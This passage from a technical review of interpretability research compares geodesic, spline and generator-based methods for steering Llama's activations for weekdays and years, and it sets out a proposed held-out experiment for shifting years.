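where ε is a small constant that gives every direction some length. A step that changes the predictions a lot counts as long. The steering path is the geodesic, the shortest path under this measure, and an optimiser finds it separately for each pair of endpoints.

On the same four tasks, the baselines had 12 times the energy of the geodesics for weekdays and 2.4 times for months, but less energy for letters and ages. The geodesics gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability that the better baseline did. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't equal, because their method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, whereas the spline and the straight line replaced only 64 components and left the rest of the original prompt's activation in place. The weekday result also comes from only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings.

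### Smooth steering near the output

Layer 28 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, so little computation remains to alter the edit. *Spokes, not a Ring* repeated the weekday steering at layer 2. This time, equal movements round the curve barely changed the predictions near each day but changed them quickly between days. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2. The response was weakest at the seven days and along the rays extending outwards from them, the "spokes" of the title.

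Part of the pattern comes from the model having a separate output token for each weekday. When the researchers removed the weekday words from the predictions, the steps became smaller but didn't disappear.

They also tested whether a point between two days represents a time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves Mistral's activation from Monday towards Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving the activation the same distance off the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier in the direction associated with "early" and 1.1 hours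 later in the direction associated with "late".

So the weekday circle gives little reason to prefer a continuous operator over a matrix that moves exactly one day. It also confirms that an operator's errors may not show up in the model's behaviour, because an activation that lands slightly to one side of a day has almost the same effect as one that lands on it.

### A path or an operator

A spline or a geodesic can follow any smooth curve, with the values spaced in any way, and doesn't need a group. But it must be fitted to every stretch of the curve it will cover. A spline through the averages for Monday to Thursday contains no information about Friday, while a generator fitted to those four days gives a definite prediction for Friday, which could be wrong.

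An operator isn't always the simpler description. In 64 dimensions, the weekday averages contain 7 × 64 = 448 numbers, while a generator has 4,096. The generator has fewer numbers only when there are few dimensions or the feature has many values. For 100 years in eight dimensions, the averages contain 800 numbers, while a generator that can also shift points has 72, with 64 for the matrix and eight for the shift.

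Stored averages can also work better than a fixed rotation when the context changes. As the section on dates described, the surrounding text often shifts all seven weekdays by the same offset m. Adding the difference between the averages for Thursday and Monday leaves m unchanged, so the edit moves Monday to Thursday's position in that context. A rotation about a fixed centre also rotates m, so the result is in the wrong position. The stored difference can therefore be reused in different contexts but not for different starting days, while the fixed rotation can be reused for different starting days but not in different contexts.

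One generator could do both if the rest of the activation reveals the offset. Let z be the point in the weekday plane and w the other components, and suppose that m = Bw for some matrix B. Then the linear flow

dz/dt = J(z − Bw), dw/dt = 0

turns z about the correct centre in every context. Its solution is z(t) = Bw + exp(tJ)(z₀ − Bw). Whether such a B exists in a real model is an empirical question, and a fit to averages can't answer it because averaging removes the differences between contexts.

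### The missing test: shifting a year

No published work appears to have fitted sparse generators and their exponentials to a language model's features. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) comes closest on sparsity. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, but it represents each change as a sparse sum of vectors rather than generators. *MapFormer* uses exponentials of generators, but its designers built them into the network before training. Erdogan and Lucic fitted a single matrix to image networks, but it has no parameter for how much of the change to apply.

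Years would be a good feature for the missing experiment, because they have many values and a known unit. Given the prompt "The lease began in 1935 and ran for three years. It ended in", the model should answer 1938. Adding ten years to the activation for 1935 should change the answer to 1948.

The researcher first has to find where an edit can work. A year often takes up several tokens, so changing only the last one leaves the others still available to later layers. Copying whole activations from a prompt about 1945 into the prompt being edited would show which layer and tokens determine the answer. The success rate of this copying is also an upper limit for every other method.

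Suppose the researcher records activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in 40 different sentences and reduces them to eight principal components. The data would be split as follows:

| | Used for fitting | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 30 | 10 |
| Steps in years | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 7, 10, −5 |
| Years | 1900–1959, 1970–1989 | 1960–1969, 1990–1999 |

No pair used for fitting would start or end in a held-out year, and the principal components would come from the fitting data alone. Holding out the 1960s would test whether a method can fill a gap, and holding out the 1990s would test whether it can continue beyond the data. With 80 years and eight components, there are far more equations than unknowns, so a good fit wouldn't be trivial. Repeating the procedure with the years shuffled would check this.

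The number of years s between two points is known, so the researcher can fit the generator A with the objective from *MANGO*, using s as the coefficient. The researcher appends a constant 1 to each reduced activation z so that A can also shift points. The language model must stay frozen throughout, so the researcher skips the final joint training that Connor and colleagues used.

The experiment should compare the generator with three other methods. The first is vector addition, z + sv, with the same vector v for all years. The second is a spline through the averages for the fitting years. The third is an unconstrained matrix M_s, fitted separately for each step s.

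For three of the four methods, two shifts of five years equal one shift of ten by construction, because exp(5A)exp(5A) = exp(10A), adding 5v twice adds 10v, and moving five years along a spline twice moves ten. Checking this equality therefore doesn't test these methods. A useful test is whether the shifted activation matches the one the model produces when the same sentence contains a year ten years later, and whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

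The researcher can test the unconstrained matrices by composition, fitting M₁₀ separately on ten-year pairs from the fitting years and comparing it with M₅M₅. If they differ by more than noise could produce, no single generator can account for both steps. Noise has to be kept low because it makes a least-squares fit shrink its predictions. A one-year matrix that loses 3% of the signal would keep only 74% after ten applications. Averaging over sentences before fitting would reduce the noise, but it would also hide any effect of context.

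A stricter test would add five years at one layer and five more at a later layer, using an operator fitted separately at each. Algebra doesn't guarantee a total of ten here, because the model has to process the first change correctly before the second is applied.

Ten years is also an easy step in that it leaves the last digit unchanged, and language models partly represent years by their last digit. An operator that ignored this digit could pass the ten-year test but fail on a seven-year step. Uneven spacing between the representations of years, as in GPT-2 small, is another likely cause of failure.

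The results should include the distance from the correct activation, measured in years along the curve, as well as the model's answers. They should also include questions that the edit ought to leave alone, such as who signed the lease. Different patterns of success would support different descriptions:

| Result on held-out data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Vector addition does as well as the generator | The curve is nearly straight over the distances tested |
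| The spline fills in the 1960s but the generator doesn't | Years lie on a smooth curve that no linear flow on these components traces |
| The separate matrices work, but M₅M₅ differs from M₁₀ | Each step is linear, but the steps don't form a one-parameter group |
| The generator works in the 1990s and in new sentences | One matrix moves years from starting points it wasn't fitted to |

In this version the researcher supplies both the feature and the amount, so the fit needs no sparsity. If this works, the researcher could then mix pairs that differ in year, month or character count, hide which feature changed and by how much, and fit a dictionary of generators with an L1 penalty. The researcher would know the correct answer, as Miao and Rao did when they hid the amounts of six image transformations.
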